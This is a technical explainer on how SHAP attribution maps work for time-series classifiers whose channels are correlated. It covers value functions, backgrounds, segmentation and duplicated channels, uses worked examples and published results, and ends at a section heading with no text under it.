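# SHAP attribution maps for time-series classifiers with correlated channels: what they can and cannot show

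## What does a SHAP map of a time-series classifier show?

A time-series classifier is a model that assigns a recording made over time to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a heartbeat to a diagnosis or a machine's sensor log to a level of wear. Many of these models are neural networks or large ensembles of decision trees, and nobody can tell from their parameters why they produced a particular output. Engineers and researchers therefore often compute an attribution map, a table with one number for each part of the recording that measures how much that part contributed to the output. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is among the most popular ways to compute these numbers. It takes a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players and applies it to a model's inputs. The rule is exact, but applying it to a recording requires several further choices, which usually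 can't be seen in the finished map.

### From recording to coloured signal

Most recordings contain several parallel signals, called channels, such as the leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG) or the axes of an accelerometer. A recording with $d$ channels and $L$ time points is a table $x$ with $d$ rows and $L$ columns. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) uses one such dataset, UWAVE, in which the three rows are the axes of an accelerometer that tracks a moving hand and the 315 columns are moments in time. The task is to identify which of eight gestures produced these 945 numbers.

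The classifier takes the whole table as input. *PE-TSFM* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a network that grades the wear of power converters, describes the usual design. The network turns the table into one raw score per class, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. SHAP explains a single number, so the user picks one class and lets $f(x)$ stand for its score or its probability. The same recording therefore has a different map for every class.

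An overlay is an attribution map drawn as colour on top of the raw signal. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example, using a recording of an actor's arm as it either draws a gun or points a finger. Red marks the stretches that contributed towards the correct class, "point", and blue marks those that contributed against it. That recording has one channel. With several channels, an overlay is a stack of coloured traces, and the viewer compares colours between traces as well as along each one.

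### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley worked out his rule in the early 1950s for games in which players cooperate and earn something jointly. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described a player's value as his "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If the players walk into an empty room one at a time in random order, each gets credit for the change their arrival makes to what the people in the room can earn together. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

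Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ players and let $v(S)$ be what a group $S$ earns by itself. The value of player $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The term in brackets is the change when player $i$ joins the group $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

For example, suppose a classifier has two channels, A and B, and gives the chosen class a probability of 0.5 given neither channel, 0.7 given only A, 0.6 given only B, and 0.9 given both. Adding A first raises the probability by 0.2, and then adding B raises it by another 0.2. Adding B first raises it by 0.1, and then adding A raises it by 0.3. Averaging over the two orders gives A a value of 0.25 and B a value of 0.15.

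Alone, A contributes 0.2 and B contributes 0.1. The remaining 0.1 appears only when both are present, and the rule splits it evenly, adding 0.05 to each. Every Shapley value combines individual and joint contributions in this way, so a reader can't tell from 0.25 and 0.15 alone how much came from each channel by itself and how much from the combination.

Three properties of the rule matter for reading a map:

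- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, here $0.9-0.5=0.4$.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group receives zero.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies both these properties and additivity (the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, proved a similar uniqueness result for explanations that take the form of a sum. People often cite these theorems as the reason to trust SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, objected that the theorems assume a given $v$, but a classifier doesn't define one, and different choices of $v$ give very different results.

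### What the output is when part of the input is missing

A group of players can earn money while the others stay at home. A classifier that expects three channels cannot run on two, because every cell of the table needs a number. Somebody has to decide what fills the empty cells. That decision is the value function, the rule that gives the model's output when only some inputs are known, and the values or samples that stand in for absent inputs are the background. Write $x_S$ for the inputs that are present and $b$ for a background recording, with $b_{\bar S}$ for the part of it that fills the gaps. Three forms are common:

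- Fixed reference: $v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$, with a single recording $b$ supplying all the missing values.
- Interventional: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{b}\,f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$, the average over many background recordings, chosen without regard to the inputs that are present.
- Conditional: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr)$, the average over recordings $X$ that agree with $x$ on the inputs that are present.

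The choice of the reference $b$ can also change a map substantially. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, use the model $f=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the reference $(0,0)$, changing either input alone leaves $f$ at 0, so each receives one half. With the reference $(1,0)$, the first input already has its final value and receives 0, so the second receives all of the credit. Both results are valid because they attribute different changes in $f$, one from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and the other from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

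Interventional and conditional SHAP agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which the channels of a real recording seldom are. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a value of zero, as one would hope. Conditional SHAP gave it a nonzero value, because knowing someone's body mass index changes the waist circumference one would expect. The dummy property still holds for $v$, but $v$ now reflects relationships in the data as well as the model.

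Interventional SHAP combines observed values with unrelated background values, so it can query the classifier on recordings that could never occur. Conditional SHAP avoids these recordings, but only by adding a model of how the inputs depend on one another. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes both the impossible recordings and the need for an extra model as serious problems.

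A map labelled "SHAP" may use either form. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional form, then simplified the computation by assuming independent inputs, which gives the interventional form. Assuming a linear model as well allows a single average recording to serve as the background. KernelSHAP, their general-purpose estimator, uses the interventional form by default, as Sarpong and Commey note. Recent work still uses both forms. *TempShap* (2026), a method for forecasting models, uses the interventional form in its main analysis, while *GRAIL* (2026) fills the removed parts of a series with a generative model that takes the remaining parts into account.

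### How the method copes with long signals

If each of the 945 cells in a UWAVE recording were a player, the formula would run over $2^{945}$ groups. Exact computation generally becomes infeasible at around 20 players, so practical tools estimate the values from a sample of orderings. *TempShap* traces this idea to work by Castro and colleagues and by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that predates SHAP. The program draws a random ordering, starts from the background recording, and switches the players to their real values one at a time. After each switch, it runs the classifier and credits the change in output to that player. It then repeats this for more orderings and averages the results. Each ordering requires one run of the classifier per player, plus one for the starting point. The estimate is unbiased, and its noise shrinks as the number of orderings grows.

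This is still slow with thousands of cells. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) reports that computing SHAP explanations took 7.15 hours for one dataset and 24 hours for another. Most authors therefore reduce the number of players by dividing each channel into segments, runs of consecutive time points that enter and leave together. Ten segments per channel would take UWAVE from 945 players to 30.

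The input can also be divided into players in other ways. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) lists SHAP variants whose players are single cells, whole time steps, fixed windows or longer subsequences. When each player includes every channel, the map contains no comparison between channels, however finely it divides time.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *TSHAP*, go to the extreme of two players in a single-channel series: a window $w$ and everything outside it. The value of the window is the two-player calculation from above,

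$$\phi(w)=\tfrac12\bigl(f(x)-f(x\text{ without }w)\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(f(w\text{ alone})-f(b)\bigr),$$

and needs only four outputs of the classifier. The program slides the window along the series and gives each time point the average over the windows that contain it. The price is some blur, since relevant points share their credit with irrelevant neighbours.

Dividing a series into segments also assumes that the classifier responds to shapes at particular moments. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the case where it responds instead to the frequency content of the whole signal. Replacing a segment that contains a spike then changes the spectrum and therefore the output, so the map highlights that segment even though the classifier does not use its position in time.

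The map also depends on the background, the values that replace missing segments. Programs commonly use zeros, the default in some explanation libraries such as Captum, or the average of the training recordings at each time point. An all-zero series is often not neutral to a classifier. When Le Nguyen and Ifrim trained the classifier ROCKET on 49 two-class datasets and gave it an all-zero series, it assigned one class a probability above 0.95 on 42 of them. Because of efficiency, if the all-zero series gets a probability of 0.99 for some class and the real recording gets 0.98, the whole map must add up to −0.01, regardless of what the classifier detected in the recording.

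Le Nguyen and Ifrim also wrote a small classifier by hand, so that they knew the correct attributions, and compared these with SHAP maps computed using different backgrounds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in direction and 0 is none, the zero background scored −0.174, the training data scored 0.906, and a series built to lie on the boundary between the two classes scored 0.911. They recommend a background for which the classifier's output is close to 0.5. This advice is sensible for two classes, but an artificial example with one channel is weak evidence for it in other settings.

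### From segment values back to colours

Each segment has a single SHAP value, but an overlay needs a colour at every time point. The simplest solution is to copy the segment's value to each of its points. Papadeas and colleagues object that the points' values then no longer add up to the segment's value, so a 50-point segment with a value of 0.20 would contribute 10 to the total. They instead divide the value by the segment's length, which restores the sum.

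When a segment's SHAP value is divided evenly among its time points, the colour shows contribution per point. A 50-point segment worth 0.20 then shows 0.004 per point, and a 10-point segment worth 0.10 shows 0.010, so the shorter segment looks stronger although it contributes half as much. To get the contribution of a whole stretch, a reader has to add up the values over its length.

Authors who want to rank channels also collapse the time axis. Liao and colleagues take the absolute value of every entry in the map and average over all 512 time points and all four wear levels, which leaves one number per channel. Taking absolute values can keep a channel that pushes the output up early in the recording and down later from averaging out to near zero. But it also discards the signs and breaks the efficiency property, so the channel numbers no longer add up to the prediction minus the baseline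 and are useful for little more than a bar chart of overall activity.

### Does it matter where the cuts fall?

A segment boundary in the wrong place could split a meaningful shape in two, so researchers have proposed many algorithms that look for natural breakpoints. Papadeas and colleagues compared eight methods, among them plain equal-length cutting, a method that trains small classifiers to tell the two sides of a candidate cut apart, and several that search for changes in the signal's statistics. The five datasets were very different from one another:

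| Dataset | Content | Channels | Time points | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | arm movement | 1 | 150 | 2 |
| UWAVE | hand acceleration | 3 | 315 | 8 |
| EOG | eye movement | 2 | 1,250 | 12 |
| KeplerLightCurves | brightness of stars | 1 | 4,767 | 7 |
| MilitaryPress | body positions in an exercise | 8 | 161 | 4 |

They explained four classifiers on these data: a residual neural network (ResNet), a random forest, MiniRocket and QUANT. MiniRocket feeds the responses of many small filters to a linear model, and QUANT feeds quantiles of the signal to an ensemble of trees. They computed each map with either a zero or an average background, then scored it with perturbation tests, which corrupt the inputs that the map ranks highest and measure the change in output.

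For most pairs of dataset and classifier, the choice of segmentation or background hardly changed the scores. Equal-length segments did as well as those from the elaborate algorithms or better, and making them takes almost no computation. The background did matter for MiniRocket on GunPoint and MilitaryPress, and the segmentation mattered for ResNet on the star data. There, three of the algorithms produced very uneven segments, which scored worse than the rest under one kind of corruption and better under another, a reason to doubt the tests as well as the segments. Dividing each SHAP value by the length of its segment raised the scores in the large majority of cases, most of all on the eye and star data, where segment lengths varied most. For equal segments it changed practically nothing, since it scales every value by nearly the same factor.

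Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than how they are placed. This is plausible, because the number determines how finely a map can localise anything, but the experiments they report compare methods and backgrounds without varying the number. The evidence that equal-length segments usually suffice is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the number matters more. Only three of the five datasets have more than one channel, and the study did not examine how credit divides between channels.

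### Three meanings of "the model learned this feature"

People look at a SHAP overlay to find out what the model has learned, but "learned" can mean at least three things. It can mean reliance, where changing the channel changes the prediction. It can also mean that the network's hidden layers encode the signal, so that someone with access to them could reconstruct it, whether or not later layers use it. Sometimes it is a claim about the data, that the channel carries information about the class which a classifier could use, even if this one does not.

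Information can be present in the data, or even inside the model, without affecting any prediction. Body mass index was informative in the survey data, but the mortality model had no access to it. A network could also preserve a channel's signal through its early layers and then multiply it by zero before the output.

SHAP values follow from the classifier's outputs and the choice of background data. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input therefore have the same exact SHAP map, even if they work differently inside, so the map cannot show what a network encodes internally. The choice of value function determines which of the other two meanings the map has. Chen and colleagues ran an experiment for each. In the first, they ranked the features of loan applicants by SHAP value, set the top-ranked ones to their averages, and measured how far the model's predicted risk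 of default fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking, which tracks what the model responds to, than with the conditional ranking. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a sparse linear model, and counted how many of the 40 each ranking recovered. The conditional ranking recovered more because it gives credit to informative genes that the model did not use.

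Readers usually take an overlay in the first sense, as a picture of what the classifier relies on. Describing their coloured arm recording, Mujkanovic and colleagues write that the classifier "mostly focuses on the dip" after the actor lowers the arm. In practice, people also mix in the other senses. Liao and colleagues found current and two temperatures at the top of their channel ranking, pointed out that these fit the known physics of ageing power modules, and took the analysis as confirmation that the attributions were physically interpretable. The physics is a reason to think that the channels carry information about wear, but it does not show that this network relies on them. Liao and colleagues also credit the network's accuracy to its "learned representations", which are internal states that SHAP does not measure.

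## What happens to the map when two channels carry the same signal?

When two channels carry the same signal, a classifier can use either one or both, and its accuracy doesn't reveal which. A SHAP map can reveal this in some cases but not in others, and an example small enough to calculate by hand shows why.

### Four models that agree on all real data

Imagine a recording with two channels, each holding a single value: 1 if a sensor registered a spike and 0 if it did not. The sensors sit side by side and always agree, so half of all recordings are $(0,0)$ and the other half are $(1,1)$. Here are four models that detect the spike, with their outputs for every possible pair of values:

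| Model | $(0,0)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No test on real recordings can distinguish these models, because their outputs differ only at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur. But the models rely on the channels differently. If sensor 2 failed and always read 0, the first two models would keep working, the average would reach only 0.5 at each spike, and the AND model would miss every spike.

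Suppose the input is $(1,1)$ and the background for interventional SHAP consists of the real recordings $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, weighted equally. When neither channel is known, every model's output averages 1/2. When both are known, the output is 1, so the attributions in every map must sum to $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$. The models differ only in their outputs when one channel is known and the other comes from the background.

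For the AND model, a known 1 in one channel is paired with a 0 or a 1 from the background, so the output still averages 1/2. The first channel to arrive therefore adds nothing, and the second adds 1/2. For the OR model, a single 1 is enough to make the output 1, so the first channel adds 1/2 and the second adds nothing. For the average, each channel adds 1/4 in either order. In all three models, each channel's mean contribution over the two orders is 1/4, but for the model $x_1$, channel 1 adds 1/2 in either order and channel 2 adds nothing.

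| Model | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| average | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The four columns of $v$ are for interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP fills the missing channel with values that fit the known one, and here a 1 in either channel guarantees a 1 in the other. Every model therefore outputs 1 once either channel is known, so $v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=1$ and all four maps are (1/4, 1/4). In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used the model $x_1$ and these same data to show that conditional SHAP assigns credit to an input the model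 does not use.

Models that agree on all real data can get different maps, as $x_1$ and $x_1$ OR $x_2$ do under interventional SHAP. Models can also get the same map while relying on the channels in different ways. This happens with the OR, average and AND models under interventional SHAP, and with all four models under conditional SHAP.

The reason is easy to see with two players, because the Shapley formula then reduces to

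$$\phi_1+\phi_2=v(\{1,2\})-v(\varnothing),\qquad \phi_1-\phi_2=v(\{1\})-v(\{2\}).$$

Models that agree on real data have attributions with the same sum, so their maps can differ only in the difference between the two channels' attributions. With one channel, the OR, average and AND models give values of 1, 3/4 and 1/2, but within each model the value is the same for either channel, so the difference is zero. More recordings don't help, because the only other input that occurs is $(0,0)$, where the interventional maps are the same with the signs reversed. Interaction indices, which report joint effects separately, keep some of the information lost here.

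An all-zero reference, a common default, also fails to separate three of the models. The model $x_1$ gets (1, 0), and the other three all get (1/2, 1/2). The maps do differ if the software shuffles each channel of the background independently, which adds $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to the background recordings. The AND model then gets 3/8 per channel, the average 1/4 and the OR model 1/8. But these maps explain the difference between the model's output and its average over a background in which half the recordings never occur in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that for $x_1x_2$, which is the AND model, this average falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when independent shuffling replaces the real pairs.

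The four models are only a small selection of those that make the same predictions on real data. Because $x_2-x_1$ is always zero on real data, adding any multiple of it to a model changes no real prediction. The model $x_1+c\,(x_2-x_1)$ is therefore correct on every recording for every $c$, and its interventional map at $(1,1)$ is $\bigl(\tfrac{1-c}{2},\tfrac{c}{2}\bigr)$. With $c=3$, channel 1 gets −1 and channel 2 gets 1.5, so an overlay would mark one of two identical traces as strongly against the prediction and the other as strongly for it.

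Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make this argument for any number of inputs, since each exact relationship among the inputs gives another way to rewrite a model without changing its outputs on the data. They also tested it on a network that predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They fine-tuned the network with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, yet the interventional value for sex, averaged over the dataset, dropped to zero. An auditor using interventional SHAP would have concluded that the fine-tuned network did not use sex. The conditional values, by contrast, were similar for the two networks.

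### When the channels only partly agree

Real channels seldom match exactly. Take the model $f=x_1$ again, but let both inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$, and explain the input $(1,1)$. With nothing known the output averages 0, and once $x_1$ is known it is 1. If only $x_2=1$ is known, the expected value of $x_1$ is $r$, so under conditional SHAP $v(\{2\})=r$. Averaging over the two orders gives

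$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-r)\bigr]=1-\tfrac r2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(r-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=\tfrac r2 .$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the channel that the model ignores gets a quarter of the credit. At 0.9 it gets 0.45 and the channel the model uses gets 0.55, a difference that would be hard to see in the map's colours. Interventional SHAP, by contrast, gives all the credit to the channel the model uses at every correlation.

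Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional values for any linear model $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ with standardised inputs:

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac r2(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2),\qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2+\tfrac r2(\beta_1x_2-\beta_2x_1).$$

The first term in each is the interventional value, and the second moves credit from one channel to the other. If the model ignores channel 2, then $\beta_2=0$ and $\phi_2=\tfrac r2\beta_1x_2$, so the unused channel's SHAP value is proportional to its own signal. Someone who plotted one against the other over many recordings would see a straight line, and could easily mistake it for proof that the model had learned to respond to that channel.

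When the model uses both channels, conditional SHAP pulls their values together. Chen and colleagues simulated the model $f=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, again with standard normal inputs. If only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, the formula gives

$$\phi_1=1,\qquad \phi_2=2+\tfrac r2,\qquad \phi_3=3-\tfrac r2 .$$

Interventional SHAP gives the three inputs values of 1, 2 and 3, which are the model's coefficients. Conditional SHAP gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ values of 2.4 and 2.6 at a correlation of 0.8, and both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1. The independent input stays at 1 and the total stays at 6. Chen and colleagues also found that estimates from sampled orderings converge more slowly as the correlation rises. Every ordering gives the same answer if the inputs are independent, but a correlated input's contribution depends on whether its partner was added first.

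These formulas assume normal distributions and linear models, so they won't predict the values for a neural network applied to ECG leads. They do show that in conditional SHAP any correlation between channels moves some credit between them, with no threshold for counting channels as duplicates.

### How copies dilute one another

Splitting credit between copies also affects how they rank against everything else. Suppose a model averages four copies of one signal and adds a weaker, independent signal from a fifth channel:

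$$f=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)+0.4\,x_5 .$$

Every channel averages 0 over the background and equals 1 in the recording being explained. The signal shared by the first four channels contributes 1 to the output, and the fifth channel contributes 0.4. Both forms of SHAP give each of the four copies 0.25 and the fifth channel 0.4, so a chart sorted by importance ranks the fifth channel first. A reader would conclude that the model relies mainly on the weaker signal. Three copies would be enough to cause this, since each would get a third, which is still less than 0.4.

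If the model instead took the whole signal from channel 1, interventional SHAP would assign that channel a value of 1 and rank it first, even though the predictions on real data would be the same. The rank of a shared signal in an interventional map therefore depends on how training happened to spread the weight over its copies. Conditional SHAP gives each of the four copies 0.25 in either case, which is more consistent but always makes the shared signal look weaker than it is. Adding the four values recovers the right total here, and treating the copies as a single player avoids the split, but both require knowing which channels are copies.

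Adding values after the fact doesn't always undo the damage, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* demonstrates with some algebra for conditional SHAP. Recall the classifier whose output was 0.5 with neither channel, 0.7 with A, 0.6 with B and 0.9 with both, which gave A a value of 0.25 and B a value of 0.15. Now add a channel C that is an exact copy of B. Knowing C is as good as knowing B, and knowing both is no better. With three players, A arrives before both copies in a third of the orders and after at least one of them in the other two thirds, so

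$$\phi_A=\tfrac13(0.2)+\tfrac23(0.3)\approx0.267 .$$

B and C earn something only when they arrive before their twin, and each gets

$$\phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13(0.1)+\tfrac16(0.2)\approx0.067 .$$

B and its duplicate together get 0.133, less than the 0.15 that B had alone, and A's value has risen although its signal and every prediction on real data are unchanged. The shift comes from the joint effect of A and B. With two copies of B's signal, at least one is more likely to be present before A is added, and A is then credited with the joint effect. In a model without joint effects, A's value would not change. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* concludes that two auditors examining the same function can report different importances simply because one lists a redundant variable as a separate player.

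### The dispute over the value function

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether to use conditional SHAP, which credits channels that the model ignores, or interventional SHAP, which depends on recordings that never occur.

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional SHAP by distinguishing the features of a real-world object from the numbers fed into the model. The features may share a cause, such as the heart that produces the signal in every ECG lead, but the model's output depends only on the numbers. Interventional SHAP finds the effect of one number by setting it to a value and letting the others vary as they normally would, which is an intervention in Judea Pearl's theory of causation. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's simplification was already the correct definition, and attempts to improve on it make SHAP worse.

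Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar position from the axioms. They want the dummy property to hold for the model itself, so that an input gets zero attribution if changing it never changes the output. Their linear model, trained on data from 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten variables, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven.

Their other objection is particularly relevant to recorded signals. The simplest way to compute a conditional average is to look up the training examples that match the known inputs. But continuous measurements almost never repeat exactly, so the only match is the example itself. Knowing any single input is then enough to recover the full prediction, so every input gets the same value. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, all ten variables got identical attributions. Accepting near matches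 avoids this, but the values then changed with how near a match had to be. A poor choice of the extra model that conditional SHAP needs can therefore distort the map of a real signal.

Rozenfeld shows that, for two inputs, the conditional values are the average of the values under two causal assumptions, one that the first input causes the second and the other that the second causes the first. Neither assumption has to be true, so he concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and should be dropped.

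By contrast, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defend the conditional definition that Lundberg and Lee started from. They warn that KernelSHAP's assumption of independent inputs "may give very wrong explanations" even for a linear model. They developed better ways to estimate the conditional averages, which came closer to the true Shapley values in simulations.

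Janzing and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their own tests on linear models. In one, they repeatedly drew four features from a smartphone dataset on human activity, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared SHAP values with each input's contribution $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is its mean. Interventional SHAP was closer. But that expression is the interventional SHAP value of a linear model, just as the "true" values of Aas and colleagues are conditional SHAP values. Both groups measured accuracy against their own definition, so their results can't show which definition is right.

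The stronger argument against interventional SHAP is that it evaluates a network on spliced inputs it was never trained to handle, then reports the results as an explanation. Frye and colleagues call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem. Their clearest experiment is close to the case of duplicated channels. They generated examples with 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In 1% of the examples, the first five features followed the opposite value, and an outlier detector learned to flag these examples perfectly. A good explanation of an outlier should give its five largest values to the five features that disagree with the rest. Interventional SHAP failed to do so in a quarter of cases with very little noise, and in two thirds with the most noise they tried. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

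The failure occurs because splicing some features of one example with the rest from another often combines readings of a hidden 0 with readings of a hidden 1. The detector flags that kind of disagreement, so the procedure creates new outliers in the course of explaining one. A classifier that checks whether channels agree, for instance to reject a loose electrode, would be open to the same problem. However, the experiment favours conditional SHAP partly because the task was to find what is unusual about an example, and the correct answer to that depends on how the data were made.

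SHAP is also open to deliberate abuse. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the spliced inputs KernelSHAP uses, so that the explanations look fair. The paper calls the choice between the two value functions a catch-22.

Chen and colleagues are less pessimistic. They argue that interventional SHAP is "true to the model", conditional SHAP is "true to the data", and the right choice depends on what one wants to know. In their mortality model, conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, and the other variables received less credit as a result. Such credit is an error if one wants to know which inputs the model uses, but it could help show whether a model indirectly depends on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out.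 Chen and colleagues note that checking the correlations directly would also work for that purpose.

In their loan experiment, the interventional ranking was the better guide to lowering an applicant's predicted risk, which supports using interventional SHAP when someone wants to change a decision. But this result was almost certain in advance, because the model was a logistic regression. Its log odds are linear, so replacing feature $i$ with its average changes them by exactly $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, the quantity interventional SHAP uses to rank features. The experiment illustrates well what the ranking means, but it gives little evidence of how well the ranking would work for a neural network with strong joint effects.

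For a user who wants to know what a classifier relies on, the arguments favour interventional SHAP, because a method that credits unused channels can't answer that question, however realistic its inputs. But the four models show how much the answer can depend on untested behaviour. The interventional maps of $x_1$ and $x_1$ OR $x_2$ differ only because the two models give different outputs at $(0,1)$, a recording that never appeared in training. The maps correctly reflect those outputs, but they may not show how the models handle real recordings.

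Researchers and software packages also differ in which form they use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for tree-based models, use the interventional form by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard and does not consider the interventional one. *shapr* (2025), a software package developed from the work of Aas and colleagues, estimates conditional values and warns that interventional values can mislead when features are highly dependent.

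### A limit that applies even without duplicates

Some readers want to use a map to tell whether the output would rise or stay the same if a particular input value rose a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP values alone are not, in general, enough to determine this, whether or not the inputs are correlated.

They treat reading a map as a statistical test. The user names two rival behaviours of the model within a distance $\delta$ of an input's current value, for example that the output rises there or that it falls. The user then sees the attributions and has to choose. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all models with the behaviour in question. The theorem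 states that, for any way of reading the attributions,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the map and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem holds under four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the values add up to the output minus its average over the background. This is the efficiency property.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's value depends only on its own function.
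- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the background includes some values beyond the distance $\delta$.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Interventional SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, completeness and linearity, and the theorem describes what SHAP can't do as a result. This differs from Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

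The idea behind the proof fits in a model with one input. Let the input's current value be 0, and let the background contain the values 0 and 4 with equal weight. Completeness then fixes the attribution:

$$\phi=f(0)-\tfrac12\bigl(f(0)+f(4)\bigr)=\tfrac12\bigl(f(0)-f(4)\bigr).$$

The attribution compares the model's output at two distant points and ignores the slope at the point of interest. A model whose output is flat around 0 but 2 lower at 4 gets a value of 1, while one that climbs steeply around 0 gets a value of 0 if its output at 4 is the same as at 0. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always produce any attribution by adjusting a model far from the input, without changing its behaviour near the input.

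So a positive SHAP value does not imply that raising the input raises the output, and a value of zero does not imply that the model is insensitive to the input. The proof extends to groups of inputs, so adding up the values of duplicated channels doesn't avoid the problem. By the dummy property, an exact interventional value other than zero still proves that the model responds to that channel somewhere between the recording and the background, but it doesn't show where or in which direction.

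A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether networks trained in practice behave this badly. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks with different seeds on each. They used SHAP values to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. These predictions were close to chance in almost every case. Simpler methods such as the gradient, the slope of the output at the current input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. None of the eight datasets contained multichannel recordings, so the experiments make it plausible that SHAP also fails on time series, but they didn't test this.

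The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which SHAP values reveal the coefficients. The proof also doesn't cover conditional SHAP, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result and leave it to later work. Other methods can still show how the model's output responds to changes in its input. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. One can also run the model on many slightly changed inputs and compare the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a search can become as reliable as one likes if the output can't change arbitrarily fast. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect more than 90% of the models whose output moves by more than 1% when the features change by 5%, with no false alarms.

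Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features share a signal, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model it describes, stable when the model is retrained with a new seed, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose that one training run produces the model $x_1$ and another produces $x_2$. A faithful ranking has to put channel 1 first for one model and channel 2 first for the other, so it isn't stable, while a ranking that keeps the same order for both is wrong about one of them. The only way to be both faithful and stable is to declare a tie and give up completeness, as conditional SHAP does when it gives both channels 1/4. The argument assumes only one thing about training, that different runs can favour different copies.

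## What decides which of the correlated channels a trained classifier uses?

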